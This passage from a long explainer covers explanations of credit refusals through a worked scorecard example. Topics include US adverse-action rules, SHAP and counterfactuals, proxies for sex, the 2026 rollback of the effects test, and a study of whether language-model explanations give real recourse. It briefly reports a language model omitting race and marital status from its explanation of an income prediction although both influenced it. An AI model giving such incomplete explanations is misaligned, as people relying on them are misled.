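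The result for counterfactuals is stronger evidence that lenders can choose among valid explanations, because anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by making the change and seeing whether the decision flips. If 12 methods suggest different changes and all 12 work, all 12 explanations are valid. By contrast, when two attribution methods disagree, they may be measuring different things, or one may be wrong about the model.

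Neither study looked at letters that lenders had sent. The studies show how much freedom lenders have to choose what an explanation includes, but not how often lenders use that freedom to hide something.

### US rules require a selection

US law expects lenders to select the reasons they give for refusing credit, since an adverse action notice has to state the principal ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on how to choose them, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are not likely to help the applicant. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, so the explanation an applicant receives depends largely on which reasons count as principal.

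The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

For the comparison applicants used so far, the second method gives Ana a tie, with −10 each for income and loan size. Suppose that the bank goes back to its original table, without points for sex, and that its latest applicants have different averages:

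| | Income | Payment record | Loan size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Average of applicants just above the pass mark | 28 | 24 | 8 | 60 |
| Ana's difference from them | −18 | +6 | −8 | −20 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 23 | 16 | 61 |
| Ana's difference from them | −12 | +7 | −16 | −21 |

Ana's main shortfall is her income under the first method and the size of her loan under the second. In this example, 90% of the people who only just passed had a high income, but only 40% had asked for a small loan, so a large loan looks fairly normal among them. Among all applicants, 80% had asked for a small loan, so her large loan stands out.

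If the bank gives two reasons, Ana gets the same two by either method, but Carl would get different pairs. He has 10 points for income, 10 for his payment record and 0 for loan size. Compared with people who only just passed, he falls short by 18, 14 and 8 points, so the bank would name his income and payment record. Compared with all applicants, he falls short by 12, 13 and 16 points, which reverses the order, so the bank would name his loan size and payment record. The two lists share one reason, so their agreement is one half on Krishna and colleagues' measure.

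Both letters would be lawful. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one, which allows a lot of variation if the two methods can put Carl's reasons in opposite orders. A lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

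These methods suit a table of points like the bank's. Because the points add up, each difference in the table is also a SHAP value when that group of applicants is the background data. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one must first choose an attribution method to get comparable values. The commentary doesn't specify which method to use.

A notice gives only the reasons for refusal, whichever method the lender uses, so Ana won't learn from it that her payment record was better than average.

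An applicant may receive a second list. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. The lender must still give the reasons for the refusal. The two lists can differ and both be correct, because the second explains the score rather than the decision.

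### When the missing factor is a proxy for sex

A bank that gave men 10 extra points would be breaking US law whatever it wrote to Ana. According to the Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary, age is the only legally protected characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable, and only under certain conditions. But a model can disadvantage women even if sex is not one of its variables.

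Suppose the bank replaces the row for sex with one that gives 10 points to anyone who has had no gap in employment in the past five years. Nine in ten male applicants qualify, compared with six in ten female applicants. If men and women are alike in every other respect, and have the incomes, payment records and loan sizes of the original comparison group, the bank approves 92% of men and 83% of women. Ana took a year off to look after her mother, so she doesn't get the 10 points, which would have got her the loan. The bank's letter again mentions only her income and the size of her loan.

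Until July 2026, the effect on women could have been enough for a legal claim under Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, describes the "effects test" that the regulation then recognized. Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice could reasonably have met the same need. The bank would have had to show that employment gaps helped it predict defaults, and Ana's lawyers could have argued that income and payment record predicted them just as well.

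The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, removed the effects test as of 21 July. Under the new commentary, the Act prohibits neutral criteria only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The gap between 92% and 83% is therefore no longer enough under the regulation. Someone would have to show that the bank chose or applied the criterion to favour men.

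The rule did not change what lenders must put in their notices. If the employment gap is a principal reason for Ana's refusal, the bank still has to name it. But it can write "gap in employment" without explaining how the gap counted against her or mentioning that more women than men have one. If the gap is not a principal reason, the bank may leave it out. In Ana's case it would come third, because she gets no points for employment, 7.5 fewer than the average applicant, but is 10 points short on income and 10 on loan size.

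An unmentioned proxy was always hard for an applicant to discover, and since July, discovering one also helps the applicant less. Evidence of what the bank intended is more likely to be in its design documents and internal messages than in a letter. The omission might help Ana's case if she could prove that the bank dropped the employment gap from its letters because it knew how the criterion affected women. If the bank had never checked for that effect, she would have no such evidence to find, and the new rule gives the bank less reason to check. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the notices, which the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, described as a tool to prevent and identify discrimination.

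The change may not last. The CFPB argues that the Act contains no language about effects, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on them. It acknowledges that, according to the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, but it gives priority to the text of the Act. NCLC replies that regulators and courts had accepted the effects test for 50 years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. NCLC has a stake in the dispute because it and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development organizations filed that lawsuit on 29 October 2026. Another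 challenge was already pending in Washington.

Other laws still allow claims based on effects. NCLC points to the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home-related loans, and to state laws that may cover credit cards, car loans and personal loans. If Ana wanted a personal loan, her chances with such a claim would depend heavily on the state she lived in.

### True reasons that do not help

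An explanation can also leave out too much without any intent to deceive. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, a November 2026 study by Arunkumar V, describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. A language model explains the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation, but not the home. If the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

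The same can happen to Carl. Suppose he needs the full $15,000. He can then reach 50 points only with both a higher income and a clean payment record. The bank tells him truthfully that his income was too low. He finds a better-paid job and applies again with 40 points, but the bank refuses him because of his late payments.

The study calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. A reason, in this definition, is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal as long as the request stays the same. If Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change, the explanation is recourse-valid if and only if

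$$\Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every reason } R$$

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every reason. Carl's low income is one reason and his late payments are another, so a letter that cites only his income misses the second. If Ana is willing to borrow less, her only reason is the combination of her income and the size of her loan. A letter that cites either fact meets the requirement, and changing that fact would change the decision.

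V applied this definition to seven sets of rules. Four came from software that controls access to computer systems, and three came from US programmes for food assistance, student aid and public housing. None was about credit. In six of the sets, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that was enough on its own. In the seventh, the reasons had a fact in common, and citing any one reason was enough. V calculated these results from the rules, not from language model output. It counted every possible combination of facts equally, so the 95% is not a rate among real applicants.

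V then scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. On refusals chosen because they had several possible reasons, the share of recourse-valid explanations ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. The leading commercial models all reached at least 92%, but averaged 84% when there were four or more reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason completely and correctly, 37% would have left the person still refused after acting on them.

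Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't catch this problem. When V asked three language models to rate the correctness of the reasons from 1 to 5, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings were little better than chance at separating explanations that could work from those that couldn't. V also asked the models whether acting on the explanation would succeed. The best model would rate a recourse-valid explanation above an invalid one about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the weakest and 50% for chance.

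Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even one it doesn't suggest. V asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change and then made those changes. Only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval, although 25% to 34% were recourse-valid. The scores also depend on another language model, which identifies the facts each explanation cites. V checked 200 of that model's readings by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse in 95% of cases.

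How far these findings apply to lending depends on how the lender decides. In the benefit programmes, any one disqualifying fact is enough for a refusal. In a scoring system, strengths can make up for weaknesses, so one improvement is more often enough for approval, as it is for Ana. But many lenders also have automatic refusal rules, for example after a bankruptcy, and these work like the benefit rules. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the specific factor that caused an automatic refusal. V points out that a notice can follow the advice about four reasons and still give no recourse. If five facts each rule an applicant out and the notice names four, she can fix all four and still be refused.

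Ordinary notices do better when there is only one reason. V cites a 2025 user study by Upadhyay and colleagues in which reason codes, the short standard reasons that lenders give, helped people get recourse as often as counterfactuals did. But V also cites Cheon and colleagues, who found that reason codes often name features that can't change the decision.

### Listing every reason

The simplest remedy for a partial explanation is to give all the reasons. V added one sentence to the instructions, asking for every rule that had caused the refusal. This raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. It also made the explanations longer. The 11 smaller models cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of them a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal.

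Results were better when a program calculated the reasons and the language model only had to put the complete list into words. The three models that V tested this way averaged 95%. A lender with its own scoring model could do the same, although finding every reason is much harder if that model is a neural network rather than a short set of rules.

An explanation can be complete without listing every combination of changes. The bank could tell Carl that it would approve him with any two of a higher income, a clean payment record and a smaller loan. That one sentence covers all three of his counterfactual explanations. A complicated model rarely allows such a short summary, and a long list can overwhelm the reader.

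Sometimes nothing people can do will help, and an honest list would have to include that fact. In the three benefit programmes, this was true of 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons, again counting every combination of facts equally. V did not measure whether language models' explanations include this fact.

### Choosing the rule in advance

If the lender can't list every reason, it can at least set a rule for choosing among them before it sees any applications. For example, it could compare each applicant with all applicants and always report the two largest shortfalls. It then couldn't cite income in one letter and loan size in the next just because that was more convenient, and an auditor could check every letter against the rule.

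But a fixed rule can leave out the same factor every time. In the version of the model with 10 extra points for men, any woman with exactly one favourable feature loses at least 10 points on each of her two unfavourable ones and only 5 on her sex. A bank that lists the two largest shortfalls would never mention sex to any of these women, even if nobody intended to hide it. To prevent this, the rule would need an exception requiring the bank to list any protected characteristic, or known proxy for one, that would have reversed the decision on its own.

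### Showing different counterfactuals

Software can also search for a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another, so that the applicant sees more than one way to get the loan. If the bank asked for three with no features in common, one would change Ana's income, another the size of her loan and the third her sex. But the software would find only the first two if the bank limited the search to features that applicants can change.

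The bank can resolve this conflict by running two searches. One covers only the features Ana can change and provides the advice in her letter. The other covers every feature the model uses and shows what would have changed the decision, whether or not she can act on it. The bank could send her both sets of results, or at least give the second set to whoever checks its lending for discrimination. Neither search would label a proxy as one, since "no gap in employment" looks like any other feature. Each additional counterfactual also makes the model somewhat easier to copy, as Aïvodji and colleagues found.

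### Giving auditors access to the model

An auditor with access to the model doesn't have to rely on the reasons the bank chose to put in its letters. To test the version that gives men extra points, the auditor could change the sex on every application and run the model again, which takes very little time. Of every 100 women, 30 would go from refusal to approval.

The employment gap is harder to detect because sex isn't an input, so changing it does nothing. The auditor would have to compare approval rates for men and women, find out which features cause the difference, and test whether the model predicts defaults worse without them. This requires knowing the applicants' sex. US mortgage lenders generally have to collect it, but the rules for most other consumer credit restrict lenders from asking, with exceptions such as testing their own compliance.

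Martens and colleagues favour another way of involving regulators, and say their position is consistent with legal proposals that would make developers of explanation methods disclose a method's risks before anyone uses it. A regulator could learn from this disclosure that a method tends to leave out features people can't change, but not what a particular bank had left out.

An auditor would need more than the letters. Every refused woman's letter would cite real shortfalls in her finances. A man in the same position as Ana would have no refusal letter to compare with hers, because the bank had given him the loan.

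## How the failures overlap, conflict and cause harm

A letter that leaves out Ana's sex as a reason the bank refused her can deprive her of a discrimination claim, and it makes it easier for the bank to go on refusing other women. Martens and colleagues list seven kinds of harm that bad explanations can do, which they call caveats, after *caveat emptor* ("buyer beware").

| Harm | Example |
|---|---|
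| Wrong decision | A judge throws out a plea agreement because the explanation lists unstable employment and a criminal record among the most important features, although the model predicts a low risk of reoffending |
| Lack of adoption | A credit officer ignores a good model because its explanations are baffling |
| Privacy breach | A hospital technician learns from repeated explanations that a colleague carries a high-risk genetic condition |
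| Loss of intellectual property | Fraudsters learn from a card company's explanations which signs to avoid |
| Manipulation | A carmaker blames an accident on the road and leaves out the car's late braking |
| Unfair decision | A bank automatically discards every explanation that mentions sex |
| Missed value from explanation | A card company pays to tell customers why it did not flag their purchases |

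In their preprint, Martens and colleagues called these "actual harms". The journal version uses "risks", which fits better because the examples are invented, and adds that each harm can have several causes. For instance, the judge could have gone wrong even with a perfectly faithful explanation. Unstable employment may have raised the predicted risk while other features outweighed it, and a list of important features doesn't show that.

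### From a bad explanation to a harm

The credit officer can't interpret SHAP values and believes only income can justify a refusal, so a list with 19 other features looks like proof that the model is wrong. The officer stops using the model and decides on income alone.

With the original comparison applicants, an officer at Ana's bank who approved everyone earning at least $3,000 and nobody else would decide differently from the table of points on 25 of every 100 applicants. The officer would lend to 5 people the table would reject and turn away 20 it would approve. If the table is right about these 25, the bank loses four good customers for every loan it should not have made.

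The explanation is only part of the cause, because the officer already held the belief about income before seeing it. Martens and colleagues add that a confusing explanation can serve as an excuse. An officer who dislikes the model's answer for some other reason can use the list to justify ignoring the answer.

In the hospital example, an unstable explanation leads to a privacy breach. The technician asks the diagnostic system about the same patient several times, and each time it highlights different features, such as age, family history or genetic markers. The technician combines these with publicly known facts and recognizes the patient as a colleague. The hospital could prevent this by storing the first explanation and showing it every time. But running the explanation several times and reporting how much the results vary, as Hwang and colleagues recommend, would give the technician all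 the features at once.

A lender can also hide discrimination by choosing comparison applicants who make a sensitive feature look less influential, as Bauer and colleagues warn. In the version of Ana's model that gives men 10 extra points, the SHAP value for her sex is −5 if half of the comparison applicants are men. If the bank compares her only with other women, who also get 0 points for sex, the value is exactly 0. Sex then disappears from the explanation, so Ana has no reason to complain, and a regulator who reads only the letters won't see that the bank is refusing women it would have approved if they were men.

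The extra points had already made these decisions unfair, and the explanation made the unfairness harder to discover. "Unfair decision" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this harm, although an explanation may well prolong the discrimination it hides.

### Where the categories overlap

The comparison with women only is hard to assign to just one of the seven causes. The explanation is unfaithful because it omits a factor the model used, even though it follows SHAP's formula exactly. It is also cherry-picked, because the bank chose the comparison to hide that factor.

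Mayne and colleagues call omissions of this kind critical omissions and treat them as unfaithful. In one of their cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, although the prediction changed when the researchers varied those details. A bank could write the same explanation to hide something. The catalogue's definition of cherry-picking doesn't require a motive, but its credit example involves one, because the explanation about sex is "intentionally not shown".

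Asking whether the sender had the missing reason may help to identify cherry-picking. If the bank's software found that Ana would have got the loan as a man, and a filter then deleted this result, the bank cherry-picked the explanation. If the bank relied on a crude surrogate model that never picked up the effect of sex, the explanation is unfaithful but not cherry-picked. Only the bank's records would show which happened.

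The definitions of "unfaithful" and "incoherent" also overlap, since the first includes explanations that are "inconsistent more generally" and the second includes explanations with inconsistent elements. Dana's SHAP values, in which nothing counts against her, fit both. The label matters because it suggests a remedy. A lender that regarded the explanation as merely incoherent might have it rewritten in plainer English, which would not help, when it would help to calculate the values for the decision instead of the score.

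"Irrelevant" and "unnecessary" mean nearly the same thing. One could separate them by calling an explanation irrelevant if the reader needs a different one and unnecessary if the reader needs none. Explanations for the card customers whose purchases raised no alarm would then be unnecessary. But the applicant in the catalogue's own example, who gets the list of 100 features, clearly needed a different explanation.

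Much of the overlap arises because the categories describe different things. An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't match the model and incoherent if it doesn't suit the reader. Whether it is revealing depends on what outsiders already know, and detecting instability takes at least two runs. One explanation can easily have all of these faults. A bank can still use the list as a set of warnings, but Martens and colleagues also want researchers to measure how common each cause is. Two teams could read the same 1,000 letters and report quite different rates unless they first agreed on how to count a letter with several faults.

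### Two other ways of sorting the failures

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) sorts failures by where they arise. In this account, an explanation succeeds if the model predicts correctly, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. Failures of the system include contradictory explanations and misleading ones, which come from a wrong prediction or an unfaithful explanation method. Failures on the user's side include explanations in the wrong format, explanations that clash with what an expert knows, and biased inferences, where the user draws a wrong conclusion from a sound explanation.

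The last group has no counterpart among the seven causes, although Martens and colleagues mention some of the same biases when they describe the harms. For example, Bove and colleagues cite research in which people found longer explanations more plausible, and other research in which they gave too much weight to the first thing they saw. Ana might read "income" at the top of a list and never think about the size of her loan. A bank could test for this by changing only the order of the reasons.

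The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from what a good system should do. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out its scheme:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
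- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The fourth NIST principle covers a failure that isn't in the catalogue. Suppose a farmer with one harvest a year applies to Ana's bank. She earns $60,000 in October and nothing in the other months, but the bank looks only at the last three months, so the table gives her 10 points for income. The bank's letter to her can be faithful, stable, easy to read and complete, and still give a poor reason for refusing her, because nobody designed the table for people who are paid once a year. Under that principle, the system should have passed her application to a human.

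| Fault | Martens and colleagues | Bove and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation cites a factor the model did not use | Unfaithful | Misleading | Violates explanation accuracy |
| Two similar applicants get very different explanations | Not covered | Unstable | No principle |
| The explanation gives away the bank's cut-offs | Revealing | No category | Listed as a risk, not a principle |
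| The reader trusts a refusal simply because it comes with reasons | Part of a harm, not a cause | Biased inference | No principle |
| The model scores someone it was not designed for | Not covered | Misleading, if the prediction is wrong | Violates knowledge limits |

Of the three, only the catalogue gives disclosure and selective reporting their own categories. Bove and colleagues warn that an organization can exploit contradictory explanations, but they treat this as a consequence of the contradiction. The risk deserves more prominence when the organization is a lender, whose interests often differ from the applicant's.

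Their most useful advice is that developers should check faithfulness before anything else, because this is a purely technical task that doesn't require any users, and because the other tests mean little if the explanation is false. The bank would waste money testing whether applicants understood its letter about employment stability if the letter's explanation were false.

### Remedies that work against each other

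A bank that fixed one failure at a time could easily make another worse. Completeness conflicts with readability. In the FCA experiment, the letter with the full decision rule led to the most mistakes. Phillips and colleagues give the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as an example where brevity is clearly right, even though it leaves out why the weather service issued it. A refused applicant has more time to read, but a complete explanation of a complex model's decision could still contain far more reasons than she could use.

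Completeness also conflicts with secrecy. Every extra change the bank lists in its letters makes its table easier to reconstruct. Phillips and colleagues ask how many explanations a user needs before they understand the system, and note that even a statement of the system's limits can expose how it works. If the bank told the farmer that it could not assess seasonal incomes, a competitor would learn something about its model.

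Stability can conflict with faithfulness. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, clustered backgrounds made explanations steadier but moved them further from the values for the full data. The conflict is clearer in explanations for two similar people. An applicant who earns $2,999 gets −10 points for income, and one who earns $3,000 gets +10. A method that smoothed out this jump would give both applicants a score near zero, which would misdescribe the bank's table. Bove and colleagues regard some instability as desirable because an explanation that closely follows the model around one applicant has to change wherever the model does.

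Privacy protection can make advice useless, as when k-anonymity produces a range of incomes and loans that includes people the bank would refuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies use personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose for which they collected it. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender may break this rule by reusing a model's training records as background data for SHAP, yet the usual remedy for unstable SHAP values is to use more of those records.

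Courts have not treated this as an obstacle so far. Bauer and colleagues describe a 2025 judgment in which the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose how it had weighted each item of data and what the score would have been without that item. The court did not discuss the limit on purposes, and Bauer and colleagues infer that it considered such calculations permissible. A counterfactual search that uses only the model and Ana's own details would avoid most of the problem.

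Bove and colleagues describe researchers' attempts to resolve these conflicts by training models so that LIME and SHAP disagree less. They find this paradoxical because an explanation method is supposed to help people understand the model, and here the researchers changed the model to suit the method. A lender willing to change its model could instead choose one that people can understand without such a method.

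### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. According to Phillips and colleagues, Rudin recommends avoiding a black box in high-stakes decisions unless one can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, since nobody can try every possible interpretable model. A lender could follow a weaker version by building a good interpretable model first and switching to a black box only if the gain in accuracy is large.

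The dispute is mainly about accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 data sets in table form. A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

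Here *β*₀ is a starting value and *f*ᵢ is the curve for feature *i*. An analyst can plot each curve to see how the score depends on that feature. Ana's table is a very simple GAM in which each curve has a single step. After 68,500 model runs, Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data of this kind.

"No strict trade-off" means that a readable model need not be less accurate, though it can be. For example, a purely additive model would fail for Dana's lender. In the lender's original model, a clean payment record is worth 40 points to someone with a long credit history and nothing to someone with a short one, and no sum of separate curves can reproduce this. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest additive model (by least squares) gives 50 points to Dana and 40 to people with a long history and no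 late payments. With the same pass mark of 50, it would approve Dana and refuse the only people the original approved. The lender could fix this by adding a term for the two features together. The model would still be readable, but one with hundreds of such terms would not.

Bauer and colleagues expect readable models to lose accuracy in real credit markets. They say a simple model may group young adults, recent migrants and self-employed people with riskier borrowers. The models best able to recognize these people's strengths are often the hardest to explain. A migrant might reasonably prefer a loan from an opaque model to a refusal that a readable model can explain.

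The catalogue's authors disagree on this question. Mathias Kraus and Patrick Zschech worked on the GAM comparison, and Kevin Bauer was lead author on the credit scoring paper. An average over 20 data sets can't settle the question for a particular bank, but the bank can train both kinds of model on its own past loans and compare their errors. It should also compare errors separately for people with short credit files, because a small average loss of accuracy could hide a large one for them.

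### What Ana's table fixes

A readable scorecard removes the main source of unfaithful explanations. The bank doesn't need a surrogate or SHAP to find out what Ana's table does, and anyone with the table can see it has no row for employment stability. The bank could still put a false reason in the letter, and the table wouldn't show any rules the bank applied before scoring.

It also removes the instability from random draws, since Ana gets 10, 30 and 0 points every time. But the main reason in her letter can still depend on the comparison group, and the bank may replace the table before she applies again.

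The table makes incoherence less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ana can follow three rows, but the decision rule that misled people in the FCA experiment was also fairly simple. A readable table might not persuade the credit officer either, although *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes interpretability as a key factor in convincing people to use a model. An officer who thinks that only income matters would immediately see two rows that they think don't belong.

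Secrecy becomes harder, because competitors can copy the table without sending any queries if the bank publishes it. But the table contains no details of past applicants, so Ana can't recognize a neighbour in it.

If the bank keeps the table secret, its letters can still cherry-pick by leaving out a row that gives men extra points. Publishing the table would prevent this, but the bank would give up its secrecy. So a readable model largely solves the two technical failures, unfaithful and unstable explanations, but the bank still has to decide how much to reveal. In a published table, everyone could see a proxy such as the employment gap, but readers would have to work out for themselves that it disadvantages women.

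### Why explain decisions at all?

Martens and colleagues warn that a poor explanation could do more harm than an unexplained prediction. If the bank gave Ana no reason, for example, she might apply for a smaller loan and get it. But if the bank told her that the problem was employment stability, she might wait two years before reapplying, and be refused again if she still earned $2,800 and wanted $12,000.

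But the same authors call explainable AI vital, and good evidence shows that explanations can help. Bauer and colleagues recall an image classifier meant to tell wolves from dogs. An explanation showed that it relied on snow in the background, a fault its developers would otherwise have missed. Explanations also helped people pick the right change in the FCA experiment. Clear charts helped people spot biased loan models in Kaufman and colleagues' studies, and language models' explanations made their answers easier to predict in Mayne and colleagues' tests.

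These benefits don't all go to the same people. Bauer and colleagues point out that applicants with more financial knowledge can make better use of an explanation and may even use it to improve the figures a lender sees without becoming less risky. Others may find the explanation confusing and give up on borrowing. A bank that wanted to help the second group would have to test its letters on that group.

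Explanations also give people something to check. If a letter shows Ana that the bank recorded her income wrongly, she can send in her payslips. The letter can be useful for this even if it doesn't describe the model perfectly.

### Telling regulators about the risks

Martens and colleagues observe that people who receive explanations currently have to judge their quality themselves. Ana can't do this, because she has neither the model nor anyone else's letters. Martens and colleagues therefore favour replacing *caveat emptor* with *caveat procurator*, which puts the burden of proof on the provider. Developers of explanation methods would have to disclose to regulators in advance what risks and harms their explanations could cause in a given context.

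They link this position to *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022). In contract law, a penalty default is a rule that deliberately puts the better-informed party at a disadvantage unless it reveals what it knows. Such a rule might treat a lender's explanations as unreliable until the lender provides evidence that they are reliable.

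Disclosure to a regulator avoids some of the conflicts between remedies. The bank can show a regulator its cut-offs without showing them to competitors, and the report can be long and technical because no applicant has to read it. Bove and colleagues similarly suggest a factual description of each explanation method, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish about AI models. A description of SHAP could cover how the method handles correlated features and how much its results vary between runs.

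Many of the risks, however, depend on choices that the method's developer doesn't make. The developers of the SHAP software can warn that the background data matters, but only the bank knows that it compared Ana with 100 women. The duty would therefore have to cover lenders as well as developers. It would also have to require measurements, because otherwise a company could list the seven causes, say that any of them might occur, and claim to have disclosed its risks.

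A useful report from Ana's bank would state which comparison applicants the bank used, how often the main reason changed when it reran the explanation, which features its counterfactual search left out, and how lay readers did in tests of the letters. The regulator would need staff who could interpret the report, and Bauer and colleagues think that courts and supervisory authorities often lack this expertise. A bank that meant to deceive might still lie in its report, but it would have to lie about something specific, such as the sex of its comparison applicants, which an inspector could check against the bank's records.
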